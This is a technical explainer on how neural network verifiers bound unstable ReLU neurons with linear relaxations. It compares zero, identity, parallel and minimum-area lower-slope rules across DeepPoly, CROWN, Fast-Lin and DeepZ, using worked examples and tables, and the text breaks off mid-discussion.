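# Choosing the Lower-Bound Slope for Unstable ReLUs in Neural Network Verification

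## How an unstable ReLU is bounded by two straight lines

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has some property on every input in a region, not just the inputs someone tested. The usual example is proving that small changes to the pixels of a correctly labelled picture can't change the label an image classifier gives it. There are too many possible pictures to check one at a time. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that an image from the MNIST set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images. Fast verifiers instead compute limits on the network's output by replacing each nonlinear piece of the network with a straight line above it and a straight line below it. For the ReLU, the most common nonlinear piece, the upper line has a standard best choice, but the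 lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and that slope can determine whether the proof succeeds.

### The task

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in its usual form: prove that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. The box sets a lower and upper limit for each input coordinate. F, called the objective, is a number computed from the network. If the threshold is not zero, subtracting it from F makes it zero. For a classifier, F is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and the verifier repeats the proof for each rival.

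Finding the exact minimum of F over the box is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018), which introduced the CROWN method, mentions that an exact solver of the time could need several hours for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. A fast verifier instead computes a provable lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive because the network may fail somewhere in the box or the bound may just be too loose.

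### Stable and unstable neurons

A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Suppose the verifier has proved that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the box. We call l and u the neuron's pre-activation bounds.

If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its output equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and its output is 0. In both cases the neuron is stable. It acts as a linear function over the whole box, so the verifier can treat it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. It may be on for some inputs and off for others, and no single line matches its graph, which has a kink inside the interval. In a ReLU network, all the loss of precision starts at unstable neurons.

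### The upper line and the family of lower lines

Any line that stays above the ReLU on [l, u] must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. The lowest line meeting both conditions passes through (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ s(z − l), where s = u/(u − l).

The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the chord between its points at the two ends of the input interval. This makes the chord an upper bound over the whole interval. Verifiers use it because any other linear upper bound is at least as high at both ends, and therefore at least as high in between.

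Below the ReLU there is a whole family of candidates, the lines αz with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. Singh and colleagues prove them valid by looking at the two sides of zero:

- If z ≥ 0, then αz ≤ z = ReLU(z), because α ≤ 1.
- If z < 0, then αz ≤ 0 = ReLU(z), because α ≥ 0.

The argument does not depend on l or u, so a verifier can change α at any time, for any reason, and the resulting bound is still valid.

No line outside this family gives a better lower bound on the interval [l, u]. A valid line must be at or below 0 at z = 0, so if its slope is between 0 and 1, raising it until it passes through the origin tightens the bound. If its slope is greater than 1, it can be no higher than u at z = u, so it lies below the line z everywhere to the left of u. If its slope is negative, it can be no higher than 0 at z = l, so it lies below 0 everywhere to the right of l.

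However, no single α gives the tightest lower bound for every z. For positive z, the gap between the ReLU and αz is (1 − α)z, which grows to (1 − α)u at z = u. For negative z, the gap is α|z|, which grows to α|l| at z = l. Raising α therefore shrinks the gap for positive z but widens it for negative z.

### The triangle, and why DeepPoly keeps only one lower line

The obvious way out is to refuse the choice and keep both extreme lines. Writing y for the neuron's output, the conditions

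y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ s(z − l)

cut out a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the triangle relaxation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, identify it as the optimal convex relaxation of a single ReLU: no smaller convex region contains the graph. Any single lower line lets in extra points that the triangle rules out.

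Keeping both of the triangle's lower lines would take too much computation. DeepPoly, the verifier of Singh and colleagues, bounds a neuron by writing it in terms of earlier neurons and substituting their lines. If two ReLU outputs y₁ and y₂ each have two lower lines, there are four ways to combine them, which give four lower bounds on y₁ + y₂. In general, an expression with p positive and n negative coefficients can have 2ᵖ lower bounds and 2ⁿ upper bounds. Twenty positive coefficients already give more than a million lower bounds, and a layer can have thousands of neurons. DeepPoly therefore keeps one lower line per neuron (α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines).

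One can also keep the triangle and give all the inequalities to a linear programming solver, which avoids listing the combinations. Salman and colleagues did this, solving separate linear programs for the bounds on each neuron. Their experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, but the bounds improved only modestly. On one MNIST network trained to resist attacks, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, a fast method with one lower line per neuron proved only that the error rate under attack was at most 71.34%. The full triangle lowered this bound to 61.59%, while their attacks and exact searches had found errors on only about 16% of images.

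With exactly one line above the ReLU and one below, a linear programming solver is not needed. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that, under mild conditions, back-substitution gives the same bound as the linear program built from those two lines, with much less computation.

### Back-substitution and its sign rule

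Back-substitution starts from the objective, written as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works back towards the input. Suppose we want a lower bound on the objective, and the output y of one unstable neuron appears with coefficient c.

For a lower bound on the objective, the verifier needs a lower bound on each term cy. If c is positive, cy is smallest when y is smallest, so the verifier replaces y with its lower line, which gives cy ≥ cαz. If c is negative, cy is smallest when y is largest, so the verifier uses the upper line, which gives cy ≥ cs(z − l). For an upper bound on the objective, it uses the upper line when c is positive and the lower line when c is negative.

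| Coefficient of y | For a lower bound on the objective | For an upper bound on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | lower line, αz | upper line, s(z − l) |
| Negative | upper line, s(z − l) | lower line, αz |

After doing this for every neuron in the layer, the verifier writes each z as its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, collects terms, and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear function is easy to minimise over the input box by setting each input to its lower limit where its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit where the coefficient is negative.

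The relevant coefficient is what Zhang and colleagues call the equivalent weight, not the weight of a single connection. It is a sum of products of weights and line slopes from all the later layers. A slope chosen late in the network can therefore change the size and even the sign of an earlier neuron's coefficient.

So in any one calculation, the lower slope matters only at some of the unstable neurons. When the verifier computes a lower bound, α has no effect at neurons with negative coefficients. LeCates and Wu (2026) point out in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that lower slopes also enter an upper bound on the output, through the neurons with negative coefficients.

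This asymmetry matters when a verifier chooses which neuron to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses a verifier that tunes its lower slopes numerically and, when a proof fails, splits an unstable neuron into its on and off cases. The paper compares two ways of choosing that neuron. One counts the error of whichever line the sign rule selects. The other counts only upper-line error, at neurons with negative coefficients, on the reasoning that tuning α already handles the lower-line error. On one network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, ignoring the lower-line error cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 over the cases that both versions solved.

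### A worked example

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and applies a ReLU to each, giving y₁ and y₂. Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable, with upper slope s = ½ and upper line ½z + 1. The next layer computes z₃ = y₁ + y₂ and z₄ = y₁ − y₂.

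Start with an upper bound on z₃. Both coefficients are positive, so both neurons contribute their upper lines:

z₃ ≤ ½z₁ + 1 + ½z₂ + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This calculation uses no lower slope. Plain interval arithmetic adds the separate maxima of y₁ and y₂ and gives a weaker bound of 4, even though the two can't both reach 2, since one needs x₂ = 1 and the other needs x₂ = −1. Back-substitution keeps track of the shared inputs, so the x₂ terms cancel. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a trade-off. Each step back through a ReLU layer loosens the formula but lets the verifier evaluate it over a more exact domain, and the final bound is often better.

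For a lower bound on z₄ = y₁ − y₂ the signs differ. The neuron y₁ contributes its lower line, with slope α₁, and y₂ contributes its upper line:

z₄ ≥ α₁z₁ − (½z₂ + 1) = (α₁ − ½)x₁ + (α₁ + ½)x₂ − 1.

Over the box, the minimum of the right-hand side is −2 for every α₁ up to ½, then falls to −3 at α₁ = 1. The true minimum of z₄ is −2, so the bound is exact for the lower half of the permitted slopes. The lower slope at y₂ has no effect on this bound.

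### How an early slope reaches later layers

The argument so far assumes that l and u are known. They are easy to compute for the first hidden layer, because each z there is a linear function of the inputs, whose exact range over the box can be calculated directly. For each neuron in a later layer, the verifier runs back-substitution again with the neuron's input z as the objective, once for the lower limit and once for the upper. It works layer by layer, because each new pair of limits depends on the lines from all earlier layers. Kern and colleagues state that the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

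Lower slopes in early layers therefore also affect later layers indirectly. They help to set l and u there, which determine which neurons are unstable and what their upper lines look like. Salman and colleagues list this among the sources of looseness in such methods, because a loose bound early in the network makes later bounds even looser. LeCates and Wu describe the same effect, in which wider bounds make more neurons unstable and each extra unstable neuron adds another approximation.

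The small network shows it happening. Give y₁ and y₂ the same lower slope α. Then

z₃ ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

With α = 0 the verifier finds that z₃ lies in [0, 3], so the next neuron, y₃ = ReLU(z₃), is stable and costs nothing. With α = 1 it finds [−2, 3], and the same neuron now counts as unstable. (Interval arithmetic would give the correct lower limit of 0 here, because a sum of ReLU outputs can't be negative. LeCates and Wu's tool does run an interval pass first, but they describe such bounds as typically loose.)

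In this example, we want to prove that one output exceeds the other, and their difference is y₃ + 1. If the first layer used α = 0, then y₃ = z₃ ≥ 0, so the difference is at least 1 and the proof is complete. If the first layer used α = 1, the result also depends on the lower slope α₃ chosen for y₃, because the coefficient of y₃ is positive. The lower bound on the difference is then 1 − 2α₃, so the proof succeeds only if α₃ is below ½.

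## Three fixed slopes: zero, identity and parallel

The simplest policy is to use the same formula for the lower slope at every unstable neuron, and three formulas are common. The zero rule sets α = 0, the identity rule sets α = 1, and the parallel rule sets α = s, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper line. The *Bound Options* manual page for auto_LiRPA, a software library that computes such bounds, lists them as "zero-lb", "one-lb" and "same-slope". MATLAB's Deep Learning Toolbox has a similar setting, whose choices include "zero-lb" and "same-slope".

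### The zero rule

The zero rule uses the horizontal axis as the lower line, giving the bound y ≥ 0. The line coincides with the ReLU for z from l to 0. For positive z, the gap between them grows to u at z = u. Wherever the verifier uses this lower line, it in effect treats the neuron as always off.

With the zero slope, whenever the sign rule calls for the lower line during back-substitution, the verifier replaces y with 0. This removes the neuron from the formula, along with anything its inputs contributed through it. The benefit is that the relaxation never allows a negative output, which a ReLU can't produce. Each unstable neuron's output stays within [0, u], so a sum of such outputs with positive weights can't have a negative lower bound.

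The drawback of a flat line is that the formula no longer shows how y depends on the network's inputs. The same inputs often also affect the objective through another neuron, with the opposite sign, and in the real network the two effects partly cancel. The flat line removes the first effect from the formula, so this cancellation is lost.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses the zero rule at every unstable ReLU. A control barrier function assigns a number to each state of a physical system, such as a cart balancing a pole, and marks out a set of safe states in which a suitable controller can keep the system. When the function is a neural network, proof is needed that it has this property. That requires bounds on the network's output, and also on its gradient because the property concerns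 how the output changes as the system moves.

For the leaky ReLU, which outputs a small positive multiple of z when z is negative, their lower line continues the shallow branch across the whole interval, just as the zero rule continues the flat branch of an ordinary ReLU. A loose line is less serious here than in a one-shot proof because the verifier splits the set of states where the bounds are too loose, and the smaller pieces give narrower intervals [l, u].

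### The identity rule

The identity rule uses the lower bound y ≥ z. This line equals the ReLU for z from 0 to u, and for negative z the gap between them grows to |l| at z = l. The verifier treats the neuron as always on, so its coefficient passes back to z unchanged. The formula therefore keeps its full dependence on earlier layers and every chance for terms to cancel.

In exchange, the identity rule allows outputs that can't occur. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, but the condition y ≥ z allows y to fall as low as l. If z lies in [−5, 1], the true outputs lie in [0, 1], but the identity rule allows outputs as low as −5.

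In DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues do not allow a neuron to keep the line y ≥ z for back-substitution while recording 0 as its numerical lower limit. The verifier stores two lines and two numerical limits for each neuron, and every value that the lines permit must lie between those limits. Later steps rely on this requirement to run efficiently. A neuron with the identity line must therefore have the lower limit l. In their general formula, a neuron with lower slope α has the lower limit αl, which is 0 only under the zero rule.

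DeepPoly uses the identity line only at some neurons, but in auto_LiRPA a user can impose it everywhere.

### The parallel rule

The parallel rule uses the lower bound y ≥ sz, with s = u/(u − l). The line y = sz touches the ReLU only at z = 0 and runs below it on both sides. It is nearly the identity line (s close to 1) when u is much larger than |l|, and nearly flat (s close to 0) when |l| is much larger than u.

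The parallel line and the upper line s(z − l) enclose a strip whose height is s|l| at every z. The zero and identity lines each form a triangle with the upper line, and the bounds give the exact output at the end of the interval where the two lines meet. The zero line meets the upper line at z = l, where both give 0, and is u below it at z = u. The identity line meets the upper line at z = u and is |l| below it at z = l.

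The parallel rule also permits some negative outputs, down to sl. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 survey, notes this side effect in Neurify, a verifier that uses parallel lines. Neurify's predecessor, ReluVal, replaced an unstable neuron's output with a range from 0 to an upper limit, discarding the output's dependence on the inputs. Neurify's lines keep part of that dependence and, according to the same survey, cut 59.64% more of the over-approximation error. However, the range they give for a single neuron can extend below 0, so it does not always fit inside ReluVal's range.

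### The worst-case gap

One way to compare the rules is by the largest vertical distance between the ReLU and its lower line. That gap peaks at (1 − α)u on the right and at α|l| on the left, so the worst case over the whole interval is

G(α) = max((1 − α)u, α|l|).

As α rises, the first term falls and the second rises, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal:

(1 − α)u = α|l|, which gives α = u/(u + |l|).

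Since l is negative, u + |l| = u − l, so this α equals the upper slope s. The parallel rule therefore has the smallest worst-case gap of any lower slope. Substituting the three slopes into G gives the first row of this table, and the other rows give the values for particular intervals.

| Interval [l, u] | Zero | Identity | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| General formula | u | \|l\| | u\|l\|/(u + \|l\|) |
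| [−2, 2] | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| [−1, 9] | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| [−9, 1] | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The parallel gap is always between 0.5 and 1 times the smaller of u and |l|. On a symmetric interval, it is half the gap of either other rule. On a lopsided interval, it is only slightly smaller than the smaller of the other two gaps, but much smaller than the larger one. The parallel slope is therefore never a very bad choice at any neuron, which makes it attractive when the verifier has no other information.

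However, the worst-case gap describes one neuron in isolation. The bound on an objective depends on the gaps at the input where the final linear formula reaches its minimum. At that input, the neurons may be far from their worst cases, and a line with a larger worst-case gap may fit exactly.

### One set of coefficients for both bounds

The researchers who built verifiers with the parallel slope chose it for other reasons. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* and stated that they chose the slope for computational efficiency.

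To see the saving, take an unstable neuron whose output y appears in the objective with coefficient c. The sign rule gives these replacements for cy:

| | For a lower bound | For an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| c positive | csz | csz − csl |
| c negative | csz − csl | csz |

Every entry contains the same term, csz. The sign of c only determines which bound includes the constant −csl. The verifier can therefore compute the coefficients once and use them for both bounds. The constants differ by |c|s|l|, which is the height of the neuron's strip multiplied by the size of its coefficient.

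The same thing happens at every layer. Weng and colleagues put the slopes of a layer into a diagonal matrix D, with 1 for each neuron that is always on, 0 for each that is always off, and s for each unstable one. If A holds the coefficients at one layer and W holds the weights leading into it, the coefficients one layer back are AWD. Repeating this down to the input gives two linear functions with identical slopes and different constants. The width of the final range comes partly from the variation of the inputs and partly from the heights of all the strips along the way.

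This no longer works when the slopes are unequal. In the general step, which Roth (2021) writes out in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, the positive and negative entries of W take different slopes, and the slopes swap between the lower and upper bounds. The two bounds then need separate coefficients.

Using a lower slope other than s also adds computation. A verifier has to bound every neuron in a layer before moving on to the next layer, and the same earlier neuron may have a positive coefficient in one of those calculations and a negative one in another, which changes its multiplier. Under the parallel rule the multiplier is always s, so the product WD is the same for every neuron being bounded, and Fast-Lin saves it and reuses it for later layers.

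*Bound layers*, a more recent file of verifier code on GitHub, still has this saving. With the same-slope option, the program transforms one coefficient matrix and returns it for both bounds, instead of transforming two.

Weng and colleagues wanted to find a certified radius, the largest input perturbation for which a method proves that the classification can't change. Speed mattered because Fast-Lin finds this radius by binary search and recomputes all the bounds at each trial radius. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin took 156 milliseconds per image, while a method based on linear programming took 20.8 seconds. Fast-Lin's certified radius was 8.9% smaller than that method's.

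### The same slope from a dual problem

Wong and Kolter (2017) arrived at the parallel slope in a different way in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They wanted to train networks to be provably robust, which requires repeatedly computing a bound for every training example.

The derivation starts from the triangle relaxation and its linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second optimisation problem in which any permitted setting of the variables gives a valid bound on the first problem's optimal value. One can therefore choose a reasonable setting by formula instead of running a solver.

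In this dual, each unstable neuron has a free variable α between 0 and 1. It comes from the triangle's two lower lines. A proof can put some weight on y ≥ z and some on y ≥ 0, and if the shares are α and 1 − α, the weighted sum of the two conditions is

y ≥ αz + (1 − α)·0 = αz.

So the free variable in the dual is the lower slope.

Evaluating the dual takes one backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes gradients during training. At an unstable neuron, the calculation multiplies the incoming value by either s, the slope of the upper line, or α, the slope of the lower line, depending on the value's sign, as a leaky ReLU does. Wong and Kolter set α = s, which makes the two slopes equal and the whole backward pass linear. Weng and colleagues remark that their method and Wong and Kolter's, though built on quite different frameworks, coincidentally compute layer bounds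 by the same procedure.

Wong and Kolter's appendix gives a second justification. It describes s as the largest α that does not add an extra error term to the bound. The calculation doesn't support this when one follows it through. Suppose the verifier replaces cy by cκz, for some multiplier κ between 0 and 1, and then subtracts whatever constant it needs to keep the lower bound valid. It can find that constant by checking the three corners of the triangle, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u):

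- If c is positive, the difference cy − cκz equals cκ|l|, 0 and c(1 − κ)u at the three corners. None of these is negative, so the constant is zero for every κ from 0 to 1.
- If c is negative, the difference equals −|c|κ|l|, 0 and −|c|(1 − κ)u. The verifier has to subtract |c| max((1 − κ)u, κ|l|).

The lower slope applies only when c is positive, and in that case a slope above s adds no penalty. The appendix finds an additional term for such slopes, but the term is part of an expression that never exceeds zero, and the formula replaces negative values of that expression with zero. When c is negative, the constant contains the worst-case gap G(κ), and the best multiplier is s, which gives the usual upper line.

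The calculation singles out s if we also require the same multiplier for both signs of c. The argument for the parallel slope is therefore that it keeps the backward pass linear, and s is the best slope for a verifier that requires this linearity.

### DeepZ and the strip of least area

DeepZ, a verifier published in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), imposes the same condition by representing the possible values of all the neurons as a zonotope. The formula for each neuron is a central value plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each of which can vary between −1 and 1. Different neurons share noise terms, which lets the verifier track their common dependence on the inputs.

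A weighted sum of such formulas is another formula of the same kind, so the linear parts of the network cost no precision. An unstable ReLU does. DeepZ replaces its output with

y = λz + μ + με,

where λ is a slope, μ is a constant and ε is a new noise term. The noise moves y up or down by the same amount whatever the value of z. In a plot of y against z, the permitted region is a strip between the parallel lines λz and λz + 2μ. A zonotope of this kind can't have an upper line and a lower line with different slopes.

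Singh and colleagues then look for the slope that minimizes the strip's area. Let h = 2μ be the strip's height. As with the usual upper line, λz + h only needs to be at or above the ReLU at both ends of the interval.

- At z = u this requires λu + h ≥ u, so h ≥ (1 − λ)u.
- At z = l it requires λl + h ≥ 0, so h ≥ λ|l|.

For slopes from 0 to s, the first requirement is stricter, and the strip has area (1 − λ)u(u − l), which falls as λ rises. For slopes from s to 1, the second is stricter, and the area is λ|l|(u − l), which rises with λ. The area is therefore smallest at λ = s, where both expressions equal u|l|.

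The smallest valid height is max((1 − λ)u, λ|l|), which is also the worst-case gap. The strip's area is this height times the fixed width u − l, so the same λ minimises both the area and the worst-case gap.

The result covers only pairs of parallel lines. A zonotope with λ = 0 differs from the zero rule because its upper line is also flat. It therefore permits every output from 0 to u at every z, and its region has twice the area of the zero rule's triangle. With a separate upper line, the least-area lower slope is usually different. The proof also covers only a single neuron's plot of output against input. Singh and colleagues mention minimising the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but say this would take too much computation and could not treat the neurons one at a time.

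In return, the zonotope lets DeepZ analyse the network in a single forward pass, without back-substitution. However, each unstable neuron adds one noise term, so the analysis slows down as the input region grows and more neurons become unstable.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced Neurify, which it describes as combining linear relaxation with symbolic intervals, which express a neuron's limits as formulas in the inputs. Neurify's lower line has the same slope as its upper one, so Salman and colleagues group it with Fast-Lin and DeepZ. Roth likewise treats Fast-Lin and DeepZ as equivalent, and in the DeepZ experiments the two were equally precise on a small MNIST network.

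### The DeepPoly network under all three rules

The two-input network from the earlier worked example is small enough to work through in full under each rule. Its first layer has z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its second has z₃ = y₁ + y₂ and z₄ = y₁ − y₂, where yᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ). The first output is y₃ + y₄ + 1 and the second is y₄, so the margin that must be positive is their difference, y₃ + 1.

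The true minimum of the margin is 1. A ReLU output can't be negative, and at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0 both first-layer neurons are off, so y₃ = 0.

With the **zero** slope, z₃ has the bounds [0, 3] as before, so y₃ is stable and the margin is at least 1. This bound is exact. The upper bound of 3 on z₃ is the same under every rule.

**Parallel.** Both first-layer neurons have s = 2/4 = ½, so their lower lines are ½z₁ and ½z₂. Then

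z₃ ≥ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ ≥ −1.

With bounds [−1, 3] the neuron y₃ is unstable. Its upper slope is 3/4, and the parallel rule uses the same slope below, so

y₃ ≥ ¾z₃ ≥ ¾x₁ ≥ −¾.

The margin is at least 0.25. The proof succeeds, but three quarters of the true margin has gone.

**Identity.** Here z₃ has bounds [−2, 3], and y₃ is again unstable. The identity rule gives y₃ ≥ z₃ ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, so the margin is at least −1, which doesn't prove the property even though it is true.

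The same calculations give the ranges of the other quantities.

| | Zero | Parallel | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on z₃ | [0, 3] | [−1, 3] | [−2, 3] |
| Bounds on z₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−3, 3] |
| State of y₃ | stable | unstable | unstable |
| Bounds on the first output | [1, 5.5] | [−0.25, 5.5] | [−3, 6] |
| Bounds on the second output | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−3, 3] |
| Lower bound on the margin | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |

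The parallel column shows how Fast-Lin saves computation. Before the inputs' extreme values are substituted, the lower bound on the first output is ¾x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 and the upper bound is ¾x₁ + ½x₂ + 4.25, so both bounds have the same input coefficients. DeepZ's zonotope gives the same results. It would write y₁ as ½z₁ + ½ + ½ε₁ and y₂ as ½z₂ + ½ + ½ε₂. Their sum is x₁ + 1 + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂, which ranges over [−1, 3].

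The table also shows why a verifier should bound the margin directly. Under the zero rule, the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 2. Subtracting these bounds gives a lower bound of only −1 on the margin, because the subtraction does not account for y₄ appearing in both outputs. Singh and colleagues make this point in the DeepPoly paper, and Fast-Lin also bounds the difference between two class scores directly.

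The loss under the other two rules begins in the first layer, where any shared lower slope α above 0 makes the verifier treat y₃ as unstable. With a lower slope α₃ at y₃, the bound on the margin becomes

1 − 2αα₃.

The parallel rule has α = ½ and α₃ = ¾, which gives a bound of 0.25. The identity rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives a bound of −1. The proof works whenever αα₃ is less than ½, so a zero slope in either layer would be enough.

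The identity rule loosens upper bounds too, because it widens the range of z₄ from [−2, 2] to [−3, 3], which raises the upper line at y₄. The upper limit on the second output therefore rises from 2 to 3, even though the sign rule uses no lower line at y₄ itself in that calculation.

The worst-case gap does not predict this ranking. On [−2, 2] it is 2 for both zero and identity and 1 for parallel, which would put parallel first and tie the other two. The bound on z₃, however, reaches its minimum at x₁ = −1. At x₂ = 0, for example, z₁ and z₂ are then both −1, and the gap at each neuron is 0 under the zero rule, ½ under the parallel rule and 1 under the identity rule. The zero rule's worst case, at z = 2, does not affect this minimum. An objective whose bound reaches its minimum where the neurons are on would favour the identity rule.

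DeepPoly proves this property only because it chooses the zero line when the zero and identity lines leave equal areas. The areas are equal at both first-layer neurons because u and |l| are both 2. If DeepPoly chose the identity line at these neurons instead, z₃ would have the bounds [−2, 3]. The identity line would then leave less area at y₃, so DeepPoly would choose it there too, and the proof would fail with a margin of −1.

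## The minimum-area rule in DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly and CROWN, published at about the same time, both choose the lower slope separately at each unstable neuron. They use the identity line (α = 1) if u is greater than |l| and the zero line (α = 0) if u is less than |l|. This choice minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines.

### The area between the two lines

The upper line rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, so the area beneath it is u(u − l)/2. The average height of the lower line αz over the same interval is α(l + u)/2, so its signed area is α(u + l)(u − l)/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the area between the lines:

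A(α) = (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2.

For a given l and u, the area is a linear function of α, so its minimum on the range from 0 to 1 is always at an endpoint. If u + l is positive, the area falls as α rises, so the identity line (α = 1) gives the smallest area. If u + l is negative, the area rises with α, so the zero line (α = 0) gives the smallest area. Singh and colleagues restrict DeepPoly to these two slopes, which never increases the minimum area.

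Zhang and colleagues state the goal for CROWN slightly differently, as minimising the area between the lower line and the ReLU itself. This region is two triangles, with area (1 − α)u²/2 to the right of zero and αl²/2 to the left. Their total is smaller than A(α) by u|l|/2, the area between the ReLU and the upper line. That difference doesn't depend on α, so both versions of the goal give the same slope.

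| Lower line | Area | Area for l = −1, u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | u(u − l)/2 | 3 |
| Identity | \|l\|(u − l)/2 | 1.5 |
| Parallel | u\|l\| | 2 |
| Better of zero and identity | min(u, \|l\|)(u − l)/2 | 1.5 |
| Both zero and identity (triangle relaxation) | u\|l\|/2 | 1 |

The parallel rule always leaves exactly twice the triangle's area. Compared with the better endpoint, it leaves more area by a factor of

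2 max(u, |l|)/(u + |l|).

This factor is 1 when u = |l| and approaches 2 as the interval becomes more lopsided, but never reaches it. On [−1, 2] it is 4/3, and on [−1, 9] it is 1.8.

Choosing the wrong endpoint gives a relaxation with max(u, |l|)/min(u, |l|) times the minimum area, which is 9 times on [−1, 9] and 99 times on [−1, 99]. A verifier that uses the zero rule everywhere makes this choice at every neuron with u > |l|, and one that uses the identity rule everywhere makes it at every neuron with u < |l|.

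The minimum-area line comes closest to the triangle relaxation when the interval is lopsided. It leaves 1 + min(u, |l|)/max(u, |l|) times the triangle's area. On [−1, 99], this is about 1% more area than the triangle, which uses both lower lines. On a symmetric interval it is twice the triangle's area, and no other single lower line leaves less.

### Area as an average gap

Dividing the area by the width u − l gives the average vertical distance between the lines, which is the expected gap if z is spread evenly over [l, u]. The parallel rule instead minimises the worst-case gap below the ReLU. On [−1, 2] the two measures disagree about which line is best:

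| Distance from the ReLU down to the lower line, on [−1, 2] | Zero | Parallel | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Largest | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |

The identity line has the smallest average gap because it is exact for all positive z, which make up two thirds of the interval. Its largest gap, at z = −1, is greater than the parallel line's, but the gap is large only near that end.

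For any distribution of z, not just an even spread, the average height of the line αz is α times the mean of z. The average gap is therefore smallest at α = 1 if the mean is positive and at α = 0 if it is negative. The minimum-area rule amounts to assuming that the mean has the same sign as the midpoint of the interval, (l + u)/2.

The Python library boundlab, which computes bounds for neural networks, implements the rule by calculating the midpoint of l and u and using the tangent to the ReLU there as the lower line. The tangent is the line z if the midpoint is positive and the horizontal axis if it is negative, so the result is the same as comparing u with |l|.

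In the first hidden layer, the midpoint of [l, u] is the value of z at the centre of the input box, because z is a linear function of the inputs and a box is symmetric about its centre. If the box is centred on an image, the rule gives an unstable first-layer neuron slope 1 when the neuron is on for that image and slope 0 when it is off.

This may not hold in later layers, where l and u come from back-substitution and one may be looser than the other. Even exact bounds may not be equally far from the value at the centre, because z is no longer linear in the inputs. A neuron that is inactive for the original image can therefore have u > |l| and receive slope 1.

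### Ties

When u = |l|, the term α(u + l) is zero and every slope leaves the same area, u², so the programmer must choose a slope by something other than the minimum-area criterion. Singh and colleagues use the zero line whenever u ≤ |l|, which includes this tie, while Zhang and colleagues use the identity line whenever u ≥ |l|, which also includes it. LeCates and Wu describe the CROWN and DeepPoly analyses as equivalent, which is correct for ReLU slopes except at a tie.

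Both first-layer neurons in DeepPoly's example network are tied, so the two versions of the rule give different results. DeepPoly's version proves a margin of at least 1, while CROWN's gives a lower bound of −1, which is too low to verify the network.

Running interval arithmetic first, as LeCates and Wu's tool Luna does, makes y₃ stable but doesn't fix the problem, because the identity lines at y₁ and y₂ still turn the margin into 1 + 2x₁, which falls to −1.

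Breaking ties in favor of slope 0 is not always better. For example, the minimum of ReLU(z) − z on [−2, 2] is 0. The zero line gives a lower bound of −2, while the identity line gives the exact minimum, 0.

An exact tie in the first layer requires z to be zero at the centre of the box, which would be unusual for a trained image classifier and an ordinary picture. However, if the first layer has no constant terms and the box is centred on the origin, as in DeepPoly's example, every unstable neuron in that layer is tied. A rounding error in l or u can then be enough to change the slope from 0 to 1.

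### A larger region can give a better bound

The slope also jumps when u passes |l|, and the bound can jump with it. Consider the objective ReLU(z) − z again, this time on two intervals:

- On [−1, 0.9], u is less than |l|, so the rule takes α = 0. The bound is ReLU(z) − z ≥ −z ≥ −0.9.
- On [−1, 1.1], u is greater than |l|, so the rule takes α = 1. The bound is ReLU(z) − z ≥ z − z = 0, which is exact.

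The second interval contains the first, so its true minimum can't be higher, yet the verifier proves a better bound on it. The parallel rule's bound changes much less, from about −0.47 to about −0.52.

The parallel rule can also give a better bound on a larger interval, though the bound changes continuously. The objective ReLU(z) − z/2 again has a true minimum of 0, and its ideal lower slope is ½.

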